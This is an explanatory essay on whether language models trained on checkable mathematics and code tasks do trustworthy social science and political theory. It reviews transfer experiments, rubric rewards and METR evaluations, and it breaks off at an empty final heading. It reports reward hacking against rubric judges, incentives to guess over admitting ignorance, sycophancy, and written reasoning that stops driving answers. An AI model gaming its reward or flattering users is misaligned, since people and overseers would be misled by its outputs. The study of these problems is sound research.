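# Can AI trained in verifiable domains produce trustworthy social science and political theory?

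## What is being asked, and what makes a field checkable?

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, using probabilities learned from a large body of human writing. Since 2024, much of these models' progress has come from further training on problems whose answers a machine can check, mainly in mathematics and programming. Researchers also use them to analyse social data and work through arguments about policy, where a machine can check at most part of the work. It is an open question whether skill at checkable problems leads to reliable work on these other tasks. The answer probably differs between empirical social science (what happens in societies, and why), institutional design (which rules would produce which results) and normative political theory (which arrangements are just).

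### Answer keys and reward models

Training begins with pretraining. Developers run huge quantities of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that came next. Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, describes this as a kind of imitation because it pushes the model towards recreating the patterns in its text.

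The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a problem and writes out a chain of reasoning that ends in an answer, and a grader scores the attempt. If the model gets an algebra problem right in two of eight attempts, training adjusts its parameters to make the two successful chains more likely and the six failed ones less likely. Over many thousands of problems, the success rate rises. If people had to grade every attempt, the developer's budget for graders would limit the number of attempts. Toner points out that with an automatic grader, the main limit is computing power. This is the main reason developers train so heavily on mathematics and code.

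Everything then depends on the score. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from an automatic check: 1 if the model's final answer matches the key, 0 if it does not. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, set out the objective in a form that simplifies to

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{ans}(y) = a(x)]\,\big]$$

where $x$ is a problem, $a(x)$ the answer in the key, $y$ the model's response, $\theta$ the model's parameters, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over problems and responses. An average of ones and zeros is simply the share of ones, so training maximises the probability that the final answer is right. Nothing else in the response counts. A muddled argument that lands on the correct number earns the full point. The method works only in a verifiable domain, a field in which a program or a fixed answer key can tell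 whether an answer is right. It also needs ground truth, a correct answer that someone has established independently of the model and of whatever judges it.

A request for advice on a housing policy has no key. For such requests developers collect human judgements about which of two responses is better and train a separate model, the reward model, to predict them. Its score $r_\phi(x,y)$ takes the place of the check:

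$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_\phi(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The term on the right is a penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the probabilities of the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, have drifted from those of an earlier reference version, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A reward model only approximates human judgement, so without the penalty the model in training would learn to produce responses that score well for bad reasons.

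Training against an answer key rewards correct answers, while training against a reward model rewards answers that raters are likely to approve, and raters can approve of a false or one-sided account of a tax reform. The two methods can still produce similar results. Yin and colleagues suspect that a good reward model also partly tracks correctness, and training their small models against one improved mathematics nearly as much as training against an answer key did. But when raters are mistaken or divided on a question, nothing in the training objective corrects them.

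### What has happened in mathematics, and what people expect next

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The release included no paper in English. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams 2026) describes 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify a mathematical argument. Earlier that year, an OpenAI system had solved another of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours.

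*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The day after Alpöge's release, the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library announced that the proof was correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) lists what they did. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the library's own statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Those checks were mechanical, but the list also includes one that relied on expert judgment. Experts had read the formal statement and judged that it matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.

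That judgement can go wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and any $n \geq 3$, $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the statement is false, because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. OpenAI published 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and by Xena's count, the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main result (OpenAI never claimed that it did). So even in the most checkable field, a person has to decide whether the statement the machine checked is the one people wanted to know about, and in social science that decision is a far larger part of the work.

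Forecasts for other fields conflict. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Others expect fields without quick, easily obtained feedback to lag, because a system cannot become good at problems it cannot practise on.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that if AI systems automate AI research, which has measurable targets, a single year could bring as much progress as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and the resulting systems would be better at nearly everything. This argument does not require skill in algebra to carry over to sociology. Patel concedes that present systems are worse than humans at almost everything, though they match or exceed humans in some areas rich in "verifiable proxies". The proxies for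 general progress include how well a model predicts unseen text, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game and how many open mathematical problems it solves. None of these measures whether a claim about a society is true or an argument about justice is good. For those fields, the forecast therefore depends on Patel's further premise that intelligence is general and that gains on one measure show up on the others.

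There are doubts about mathematics too. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, finds "very little evidence" in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that current systems can ask powerful questions or open up profound new areas. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the researcher Ege Erdil gives AI only about a 20% chance of overtaking every human expert before 2029. Toner guessed at an outcome in between, in which automatic grading would spread to a small share of what people want from AI, and small hand-made sets of training examples would then be enough for excellent performance across a much wider range.

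### One question, five kinds of claim

Training and trust both depend on whether an answer can be checked, what the check costs and how long it takes. Toner shows why it is a mistake to sort questions by whether they have a right answer. Whether a certain chemical reaction will yield a certain substance has a definite answer, but finding it takes a laboratory. A poem that must meet a list of constraints has no single correct version, yet anyone can quickly see whether a given poem meets them.

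In a city that elects its mayor by plurality, the candidate with the most votes wins. Under instant-runoff voting, voters rank the candidates, the candidate with the fewest votes is eliminated in each round, and those ballots go to the next remaining candidate each voter ranked. Asking whether the city should switch to instant-runoff voting involves at least five different questions.

| Part of the question | Kind of claim | What could settle it |
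|---|---|---|
| Does instant runoff always elect a candidate who would beat each rival one to one? | Theorem about a rule | A proof or a counterexample |
| In a given table of past city elections, how does turnout differ between the two rules, allowing for city size? | Regression on given data | Running the analysis again |
| Did the change of rule cause the difference? | Causal claim | Experiments or careful comparisons, under assumptions |
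| What would the change do in this city over ten years? | Forecast of a reform's effects | Waiting, if the city makes the change |
| Which rule treats the voters more justly? | Judgement of what is just | Nothing decisive |

Instant-runoff voting can eliminate a candidate who would beat every other candidate head to head. Suppose that of 100 voters, 40 rank the candidates A, B, C, 35 rank them C, B, A, and 25 rank them B, A, C. B has the fewest first choices and is eliminated, those 25 ballots pass to A, and A beats C by 65 to 35. Yet B would have beaten A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35. A reader who distrusts the source of this example can check it by adding up the votes.

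The regression's answer is also fixed once someone has chosen the data and the formula. Another analyst should be able to reproduce the result, which means getting the published figure again by running the same analysis on the same data. But rerunning the analysis can't confirm that the original analyst chose sensible cities, years and control variables. The Fermat example has the same problem, but there are many more ways to go wrong with a regression.

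Causal claims are harder to check. Cities that adopt a new voting rule may already have had livelier politics, which could raise turnout under any rule. Nobody can observe the same city in the same year under both rules. Researchers assign the rule at random when they can, and otherwise rely on comparisons that are valid only under assumptions the data cannot fully test. Replication, which tests the claim again on new data, can raise or lower confidence in it, but researchers have no known correct answer to check it against.

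Turnout can be counted, but if the council had asked whether the reform would make local politics less polarised, someone would first have had to choose a measure of polarisation. In *Toward Responsible AI Scientists for Social Science*, Alizadeh, Margetts and colleagues give the need for such choices as their main reason for doubting that automated research will transfer easily to social science. One of their examples is socioeconomic status, which can mean a person's own income, the family's income, or some blend of income, wealth, education and occupation. Each choice relies on theoretical assumptions. They conclude that social science has no direct counterpart to an accuracy score.

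A forecast of a reform's effects on a city can be checked against what happens, but only slowly. Ten years of waiting yields one outcome for one city, which also reflects everything else that happened there in the meantime. If the council votes the reform down, the forecast is never tested.

The example of the hundred voters above also raises a question of justice. A has the most first choices, but a majority prefers B to each of the other candidates. Everyone can agree on every ballot and still disagree about whether A or B has the better claim to the office. Answering that question takes conceptual reasoning, meaning reasoning by argument about questions that no experiment or proof can practically settle. Readers can show that such reasoning is bad by finding a contradiction, a false premise or an ignored objection, but they have no test that certifies the conclusion.

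These degrees apply to claims more than to disciplines. Political theorists use theorems, and a proposal for a new institution usually combines a theorem with a causal claim and a forecast. Alizadeh and colleagues accordingly advise starting from tasks and data more than from disciplinary labels, and they list elections and legislative voting among the areas where records supply partial ground truth. But a recommendation to the city council needs all five parts. A memo with a correct theorem and a correct regression can still mislead if it treats a correlation as a cause or assumes, without saying so, that compromise candidates make better mayors.

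### Four properties of trustworthy work

To call a piece of AI social science trustworthy is to say four things about it, and someone can test each of them.

It should be accurate, meaning that it agrees with ground truth wherever there is any. We can test this directly for the theorem and the regression, but only indirectly for the causal claim. For the judgement of justice, we can test only the facts and inferences that the argument uses.

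It should also be calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence should match how often it is right. About 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence should turn out true. A forecaster who is often wrong but well calibrated is still useful because a council knows how much weight to put on the forecast.

The third property is independence from what the user or the field wants to hear. Sycophancy is fitting an answer to what the user appears to want instead of to the evidence. A tester can look for it by submitting the same data twice with opposite hints about the hoped-for result. Prevailing-view bias, which is harder to identify, is favouring a position more than the evidence supports because it is common in the training text or among evaluators. Agreeing with a common view is not in itself bias, since such views are often common for good reasons. Both faults may come from training, which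 teaches a model to imitate existing writing and then, for open-ended requests, rewards predicted approval.

Lastly, others should be able to check the work. Alizadeh and colleagues warn that a user who keeps rewording a prompt until the analysis comes out well is doing something close to p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives a publishable result. Rerunning the same prompt can have the same effect, because a model can give a different output each time. Readers can't see this search in the finished paper, so they need the record of prompts and discarded runs along with the data and code. Length and readability are poor guides to whether work can be checked. Anyone with a large enough computer can check 17 million lines of Lean, though nobody will read them, and a clear ten-page policy memo may contain nothing its readers can check.

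Human social science is the baseline for all four, and it is far from perfect. Researchers p-hacked before language models existed, and scholars face pressure to please patrons and follow fashions. An AI analysis should be compared with what competent researchers would have produced on the same part of the same question. Even if the two were equally accurate on average, the risks would differ, because a thousand researchers who consult the same model may all repeat its mistake, whereas researchers working separately make different ones.

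## Does training on checkable tasks improve work on uncheckable ones?

Transfer is a change in ability on one kind of task caused by training on another kind. For example, training a model only on algebra might improve its advice on housing policy. Transfer is negative if the training makes the advice worse. Comparing commercial models reveals little about transfer because developers mix many kinds of training and don't publish the mix. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train copies of one small open model in different ways and give every copy the same tests.

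### Mathematics practice and chat quality

Training on mathematics usually differs from training on conversation in both the prompts and the source of the score. Yin and colleagues varied the two separately. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, and trained each copy on 5,000 prompts for 15 passes with the same learning algorithm. Each copy's prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions with known answers from several subjects (mostly science and engineering, with a little economics and history), or open-ended chat requests, such as a teacher asking for help with a science project. The score came from an answer check or a reward model.

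The study measured open-ended ability with two sets of requests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. A language model compares each response with one from a version of GPT-4 and picks the better one. The score is roughly the percentage of comparisons won, and AlpacaEval 2 adjusts it for response length.

| Prompts and source of the score | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
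|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 26.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 64.2 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 65.8 | 34.3 |
| Several subjects, answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 65.9 | 35.1 |
| Several subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 73.7 | 47.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 79.4 | 61.2 |

Training only on mathematics problems raised the model's Arena-Hard score from 26.5 to 64.2, but the transfer was partial, since training on chat raised the score to 79.4. Mathematics training produced about 71% of the improvement that chat training did on Arena-Hard and only 45% on AlpacaEval. The two trained copies of the model were almost equally good at mathematics, so a difference in mathematical skill can't explain the gap in their chat scores.

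More checkable data did not close the gap. General-Reasoner, an earlier model trained on 46 times as many questions from several subjects, scored 65.0 on Arena-Hard. More passes through the same problems also helped little. The copy trained on mathematics scored 27.2 on AlpacaEval after five passes and 29.9 after fifteen. Changing the reward helped only when correct answers to the prompts could differ in ways a reader would care about. A reward model added 7.8 points on Arena-Hard with the questions from several subjects, but it has little to add on competition problems, where two correct solutions differ little in those ways.

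It is less clear what the model had learned. The share of its Arena-Hard responses that ran on until they hit the length limit fell from 25.6% before training to 3.2% after mathematics training, so some of the improvement probably came from learning to finish an answer rather than to reason about open-ended questions. A second experiment by Yin and colleagues strengthens this suspicion. They gave the same mathematics training to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already knew how to follow instructions, and its Arena-Hard score rose only from 26.0 to 27.2, while chat training raised it to 45.9. The Llama model also learned less mathematics (its mathematics score rose from 43.6 to 46.8), so it had less to transfer. But every model a social scientist is likely to use has already had instruction training, and the Llama result may be the better guide to those models.

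The scores also depend heavily on the judge, which was Qwen2-72B-Instruct for the figures above. When Yin and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash judge the same models, chat training still came out ahead, but the mathematics copy fell from 64.2 to 32.8 on Arena-Hard and the chat copy from 79.4 to 40.5. The mathematics copy comfortably beats an early GPT-4 under the first judge but loses to it most of the time under the second. Unlike a mathematics test, Arena-Hard has no answer key to show which judge is right, and the judges' preferences are part of what it measures. This matters for any use of these results outside chat, because a response can win by being clear, complete and pleasant to read, and neither judge has independent evidence on whether a causal claim in it is true.

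### Reinforcement and imitation

An earlier result helps explain why any transfer occurred. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 openly available models that do well at mathematics and found that many had not improved at other tasks, or had got worse. The best predictor of transfer was the training method. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other abilities, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked solutions written by a stronger model, often lost them.

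Since those models differed in many other ways, Huan and colleagues then trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by imitating correct solutions from a larger Qwen model, and the other learned from its own attempts through RLVR. The average mathematics score rose from 27.7 to 49.8 with imitation and to 53.8 with RLVR. On four tests that need little step-by-step reasoning, such as following formatting instructions and answering questions in a conversation, the average fell from 45.7 to 21.1 with imitation but rose from 45.7 to 53.2 with RLVR.

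A plausible reason is that reinforcement trains a model on its own attempts, while imitation trains it on someone else's writing. Huan and colleagues compared word probabilities before and after training and found that they changed much less in the reinforced copy of the model than in the imitating copy. In the reinforced copy's mathematical answers, the words whose probabilities changed most were logical connectives such as "but" and "so". In the imitating copy, the probabilities of many words irrelevant to the task changed too.

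Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. On this measure, the copy trained with reinforcement learning scores about 80% for other reasoning tasks, but most of that comes from a single planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 before training to 65.4 after. On a set of healthcare questions, the score rose only from 37.6 to 40.2. It would be surprising if algebra taught a model much about medicine, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to teach more about electoral systems.

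Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, examined the same kind of models more closely, using separate tests for calculating, listing cases, simulating a process, retrieving a fact and spotting an error. They ran these tests on versions saved at several points during training. Reinforcement learning kept the five skills in better balance than imitation did, but mathematics training carried over only weakly to tasks outside mathematics and science with either method. So the choice of method seems to matter more for avoiding damage than for producing large gains on tasks unlike the training problems.

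### Two models, opposite effects

Transfer depends on the model being trained as well as the training problems and method, which makes it harder to predict. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming, but not its performance on every other task.

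The two models had different starting points in more than one respect, since Gemma had already had instruction training and this version of Qwen had not. Cheng and colleagues offer a more general explanation. They treat an answer as the product of two stages, in which the model first picks a strategy and then carries it out:

$$\pi(z, y \mid x) = \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $z$ the strategy, $y$ the answer, and each $\pi$ a probability. A model can fail because it executes a good strategy badly or because it never picks the good strategy. Reinforcement on mathematics makes the strategies that work in mathematics more likely, and it does so for other questions too, to the extent that the model represents them as similar. With one training problem $x$ and one new question $x'$, their result becomes

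$$\pi_{\text{after}}(z \mid x') \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{before}}(z \mid x')\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(z \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(z \mid x)}\right]^{c}$$

where $c$ measures the overlap between the model's internal representations of the two questions. At $c=0$ the new question is unaffected. At $c=1$ the whole change carries over.

A hypothetical example shows how this can do harm. Suppose a model can either calculate from the premises it is given or question them. On a mathematics problem it calculates 80% of the time, and training raises this to 98%, because competition problems rarely contain false premises. Training has therefore multiplied the probability of calculating by 1.225 and cut the probability of questioning the premises to a tenth, from 20% to 2%.

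Suppose a city council supplies turnout figures from before and after a voting reform and asks how many extra voters the reform produced. The model should ask whether anything else changed in those years. Before training, it does so half the time and calculates the other half. If the overlap is 0.5, the factors enter as square roots, 1.107 and 0.316. Multiplying each by one half gives 0.553 and 0.158, and dividing by their sum gives 78% for calculating and 22% for questioning. If the model still carries out either strategy well 80% of the time, its success rate on the council's question falls from 40% to 18%, solely because it questions the premise less often. On a question that does call for calculation, the same training would raise its success rate from 40% to 62%.

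The starting model matters as well. In the theory's limiting case, where training runs to completion, only the strategies that the training problems support most strongly survive, and they keep the proportions they had in the starting model. For example, suppose a new task can be solved by checking cases or by questioning the premise. If mathematics training has left only calculation and checking cases, the model can solve the task only by checking cases.

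| | Calculate | Check cases | Question the premise | Something else | Picks a strategy that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, before | 10% | 30% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Model A, after | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Model B, before | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| Model B, after | 86% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 14% |

Models A and B both start with a 40% chance of succeeding at the new task, so their scores before training don't distinguish them. After the same training, Model A's chance nearly doubles, while Model B's falls by more than half.

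According to the same theory, imitation does more damage because it keeps only the strategies the teacher happened to demonstrate, while reinforcement keeps every strategy that reaches the right answer. In the experiments, imitating solutions from a larger Qwen model worsened Gemma's performance on every kind of task outside mathematics, and worsened Qwen's less consistently.

Cheng and colleagues describe the opposite shifts as compatible with their derivation, which assumes a fixed list of strategies and fixed internal representations. They do not claim to have proved that this is what happened inside Qwen and Gemma. Still, the derivation suggests that whether mathematics training helps with a question about society depends on how useful mathematical habits are for that question. Those habits probably help with the regression in a voting study, but they may not help with deciding whether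 the regression answers the council's question.

### New abilities or old ones used more often

This theory explains everything by changes in how often a model uses strategies it already has. Whether that is the whole story is a matter of dispute, and much of the evidence consists of two measurements. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt. Pass@N is the share it solves at least once in N attempts. If $p_i$ is the chance of solving problem $i$ in a single attempt, then

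$$\text{Pass@}N = \text{average over problems of } \big[1-(1-p_i)^N\big]$$

Pass@1 and Pass@100 can move in opposite directions. For example, if a model solves each of two test problems 10% of the time, its Pass@1 is 10% and its Pass@100 is practically 100%. If training then raises its success rate to 60% on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second, Pass@1 rises to 30% and Pass@100 falls to 50%.

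Yue and colleagues (2025), whose work Cheng and colleagues review, found this pattern in real models. Training raised accuracy on the first attempt, but with enough attempts the untrained model solved more problems. This suggests that training made the model more reliable at things it could already do, but less able to do some things it had managed only occasionally. Liu and colleagues (2025) reported instead that longer training widens the range of problems a model can solve. Cheng and colleagues obtained both results. In their tests, training most often raised Pass@1 and lowered Pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task the original Qwen rarely solved, training raised Pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

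Even the BoxNet result doesn't prove that training created a new ability. A strategy the model uses once in ten thousand attempts has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,024 attempts, and training may have made it common enough to appear. Cheng and colleagues also compared strategies directly by having another model sort the written solutions to 240 questions by their main idea. They found that 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that was missing from the original model's answers to the same question. But they had only 16 original answers per question, and a strategy the original model used 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 in 44% of cases.

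Another experiment supports the view that training mostly brings out what is already there. In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on a single mathematics problem, used repeatedly. Training on one prealgebra problem raised the model's average score across subjects from physics to biology from 6.4 to 29.2, while training on the full MATH collection of about 8,000 problems raised it to only 19.5. One problem can't contain much biology, so the model must already have had the knowledge, and training only got the model to use it. Some of the gain may not require training, since putting a prealgebra example in the prompt, with no reinforcement training, raised the average to 19.4.

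For a user, it matters more that a model uses an ability reliably than that the ability is new. In mathematics, a developer can sample a thousand attempts and use a checker to find one that works, so even a rare success is useful. A political theorist would have to read a thousand arguments to find the good ones. Without a checker, the quality of the first attempt matters most, so training that makes existing habits more frequent is valuable even if it adds no new abilities, provided those habits suit the field.

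### What an answer key leaves out

Readers of political theory mostly want the argument, and checking only the answer leaves the argument untested. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to a model's reasoning when training rewards only the final answer. They cut the reasoning short at successive points and checked whether the model had already settled on its final answer. If it had, the rest of the reasoning had made no difference. They also gave the reasoning to a second model without the question, to see whether the reasoning alone led to an answer.

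Yu and colleagues ran this test on 40 types of puzzle with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training generally improved accuracy, but on 19 of the 40 types the written reasoning came to affect the answer less, and on 17 it became a poorer guide for the second model. In some cases the model gave vague plans followed by correct answers, and training it to answer without reasoning worked about as well. The problem looks fixable, since both measures improved and accuracy held up when they added a reward for reasoning that affected the answer and was sufficient to reach it. But they could add this reward safely because they still had an answer key to check accuracy during training.

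The usual check also scores "I don't know" as 0, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. The incentive to guess was even stronger in one of the setups Yin and colleagues used, where a wrong answer scored 0 and a response with no final answer scored −0.5.

*The best model for philosophy and conceptual research*, a post on the blog Inspecting Intelligence, turns these concerns into the hypothesis that heavy training on checkable answers may damage open-ended thinking by narrowing the range of ideas a model produces and teaching it not to admit uncertainty. The post adds worse prose as a third, less important harm. If the hypothesis is right, a version of the model saved partway through training might be better at philosophy than the finished product.

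Consistent with this, OpenAI's o3 model made up answers to factual questions about people 33% of the time, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Inspecting Intelligence notes that most measurements of narrowing count different wordings, and a model might express the same number of ideas in fewer ways. Cheng and colleagues come closer to measuring ideas by comparing strategies. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after mathematics training. That is a modest drop, and some of the lost strategies were presumably bad ones, since the problems had right answers.

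There are also reasons to doubt the hypothesis. By 2022, before training on checkable answers became common, researchers had already described a loss of variety in models trained on human preferences, and later work found losses at every stage of training. Prompting for several alternatives can bring some of the variety back. Training on checkable problems also seems to improve a model's ability to keep a long argument consistent and check each step, which philosophical work requires. Yin and colleagues found that chat quality levelled off rather than declined as mathematics training went on. However, their runs took about three hours on eight processors, and the hypothesis concerns training on a far larger scale.

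Training on checkable tasks might lead a model to treat unsettled questions as settled, for instance by naming the correct moral theory when someone asks which one it is. This possibility matters most for political theory, but the blog's author knows of no measurement of it. Nor does the author know of any study comparing conceptual work by versions of one model that had different amounts of each kind of training. The author proposes making that comparison. Developers would save a copy of the model before and after each major kind of training, and philosophers would grade whether each copy notices bad premises, weighs alternatives and keeps track of its uncertainty. Forecasting questions whose outcomes are now known would provide a cheaper first test. Outside researchers could start with open model families that come in base, instruction-trained and reasoning versions.

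Bai and colleagues have already shown that testing saved versions is practical, although their tests covered skills such as calculation and error-spotting. The comparison would still be messy, because companies interleave the different kinds of training, and a version saved before any reinforcement learning may already have been trained to imitate the reasoning of a model that had it. Replacing the philosophers with an AI judge would make the test cheaper but might make its results less reliable. If developers then trained a model against that judge, they would pull it towards the answers the judge already favours. A rubric reward, which is a training score given by a model that marks an answer against a written list of criteria, carries the same risk.

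### Judgement in the strongest agents

The models in these experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, and the strongest systems now in use are far more capable. Outsiders can observe those systems only as finished products. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes its tests of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The models' agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, as in rewriting an existing program or finding security flaws. They were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement or a sense of what an opponent would do.

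In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update on public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update included two tasks that depend on judgement. Models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. They also scored philosophical arguments, and did so less well than humans. Scoring philosophical arguments is closer to political theory than anything in the training experiments, and the result bears on the idea of using models to judge work in that field.

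The gap may be closing. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on test design, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. The pace is unclear, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The cause of the gap is also unclear. OpenAI also found that its models did worse on real tasks set by its employees than on METR's original ones, but the real tasks were both harder and less verifiable. Difficulty alone could explain some of the difference, as could vague instructions or missing background knowledge. Newsroom America reports that people disagree about how to interpret the difference. Separating these explanations would require comparing checkable and uncheckable tasks of equal difficulty, but without an answer key it is hard to tell whether two tasks are equally difficult.

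## Can a training reward be built where there is no answer key?

Developers can train a model directly on policy memos or essays, instead of relying on transfer from mathematics, if they have a substitute for the answer key, such as a list of criteria, a good answer written in advance, or the record of what a field has chosen to publish. All of these can produce scores at the scale training requires, and researchers have reported gains with each. But the score is only a proxy for the quality the developer wants, and training can raise the score without improving the quality.

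### Marking against a rubric

A rubric reward replaces one hard judgement with several easier ones. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested the method on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. For each question, a strong language model read a reference answer, wrote a list of criteria and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B, then wrote 16 responses, and GPT-4o-mini acted as the judge, deciding which criteria each response met. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

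$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j(x,y)$ is 1 if response $y$ to question $x$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. An essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and avoiding a pitfall 0.9. If the only criterion is that the answer matches the key, the formula gives the RLVR reward.

One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with about 150 because rapid correction is dangerous. The rubric gives separate credit for the formula, the safe dose and the reason for the difference, so a response with good reasoning and a mistake at the end still earns partial credit.

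The best results came from a variant in which the judge read the whole rubric and then gave a single mark out of ten. Compared with training against a judge that had no rubric, the relative gain was up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking criteria written by doctors, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with an answer key. GPT-4o-mini also marked the HealthBench test, so part of the larger gain may reflect that judge's habits.

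Gunjal and colleagues also measured how much the reference answers mattered. On HealthBench, training against a judge with neither a rubric nor a reference answer gave a score of 23.9%. The score rose to 31.7% with a reference answer alone, 32.0% with a rubric written without one, and 35.9% with a rubric written from one. Much of the benefit therefore depends on already having a good answer. Dropping the pitfall criteria made no difference, perhaps because the model writing them has to predict which mistakes will matter.

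### A memo that scores well and is wrong

Suppose a city council wants a short memo on whether to adopt instant-runoff voting, and supplies figures showing that turnout rose by six points in cities that switched. Those cities also moved their local elections to the day of a national election, which could explain the whole rise. A developer writes six criteria for scoring the memo and uses Gunjal and colleagues' weights.

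| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a clear recommendation | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Estimates the effect on turnout | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Avoids treating a correlation as a cause | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Explains how the votes are counted | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives an argument against the reform | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions the cost of new ballots | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| **Score** | 4.6 | 3.7 / 4.6 = 0.80 | 3.3 / 4.6 = 0.72 |

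Memo A tells the council that the reform will raise turnout by six points. Memo B points out the change of date, explains that the new rule's effect can't be determined from the figures, and recommends waiting for better evidence. Memo A is wrong on the main question but still scores higher, so training would produce more memos like it. Memo A could get full marks by adding that "turnout depends on many factors", if the judge accepted this as enough caution.

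The developer could add a criterion for noticing the change of date, but only after someone had found the flaw, which is the hardest part of the analysis. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) similarly distinguishes judging an answer against a given standard from the much harder task of listing everything a complete standard should contain.

Both weaknesses show up in real training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a response with meeting a criterion and three stronger models all disagreed. In 36% of these cases, the response met only part of the criterion. In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response left unstated, and in the rest it accepted a related idea or a mere mention of the topic.

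A better judge made far fewer of these mistakes, but it couldn't make up for an incomplete rubric. After medical training with the better judge, the three strong models preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of questions when they marked against the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they compared the responses without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 while factual correctness fell by 0.85. Mahmoud and colleagues found that about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% rewarded correctness or leaving something out. They don't claim to have proved that this imbalance caused the decline, but the same imbalance favours Memo A.

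### Is judging easier than writing?

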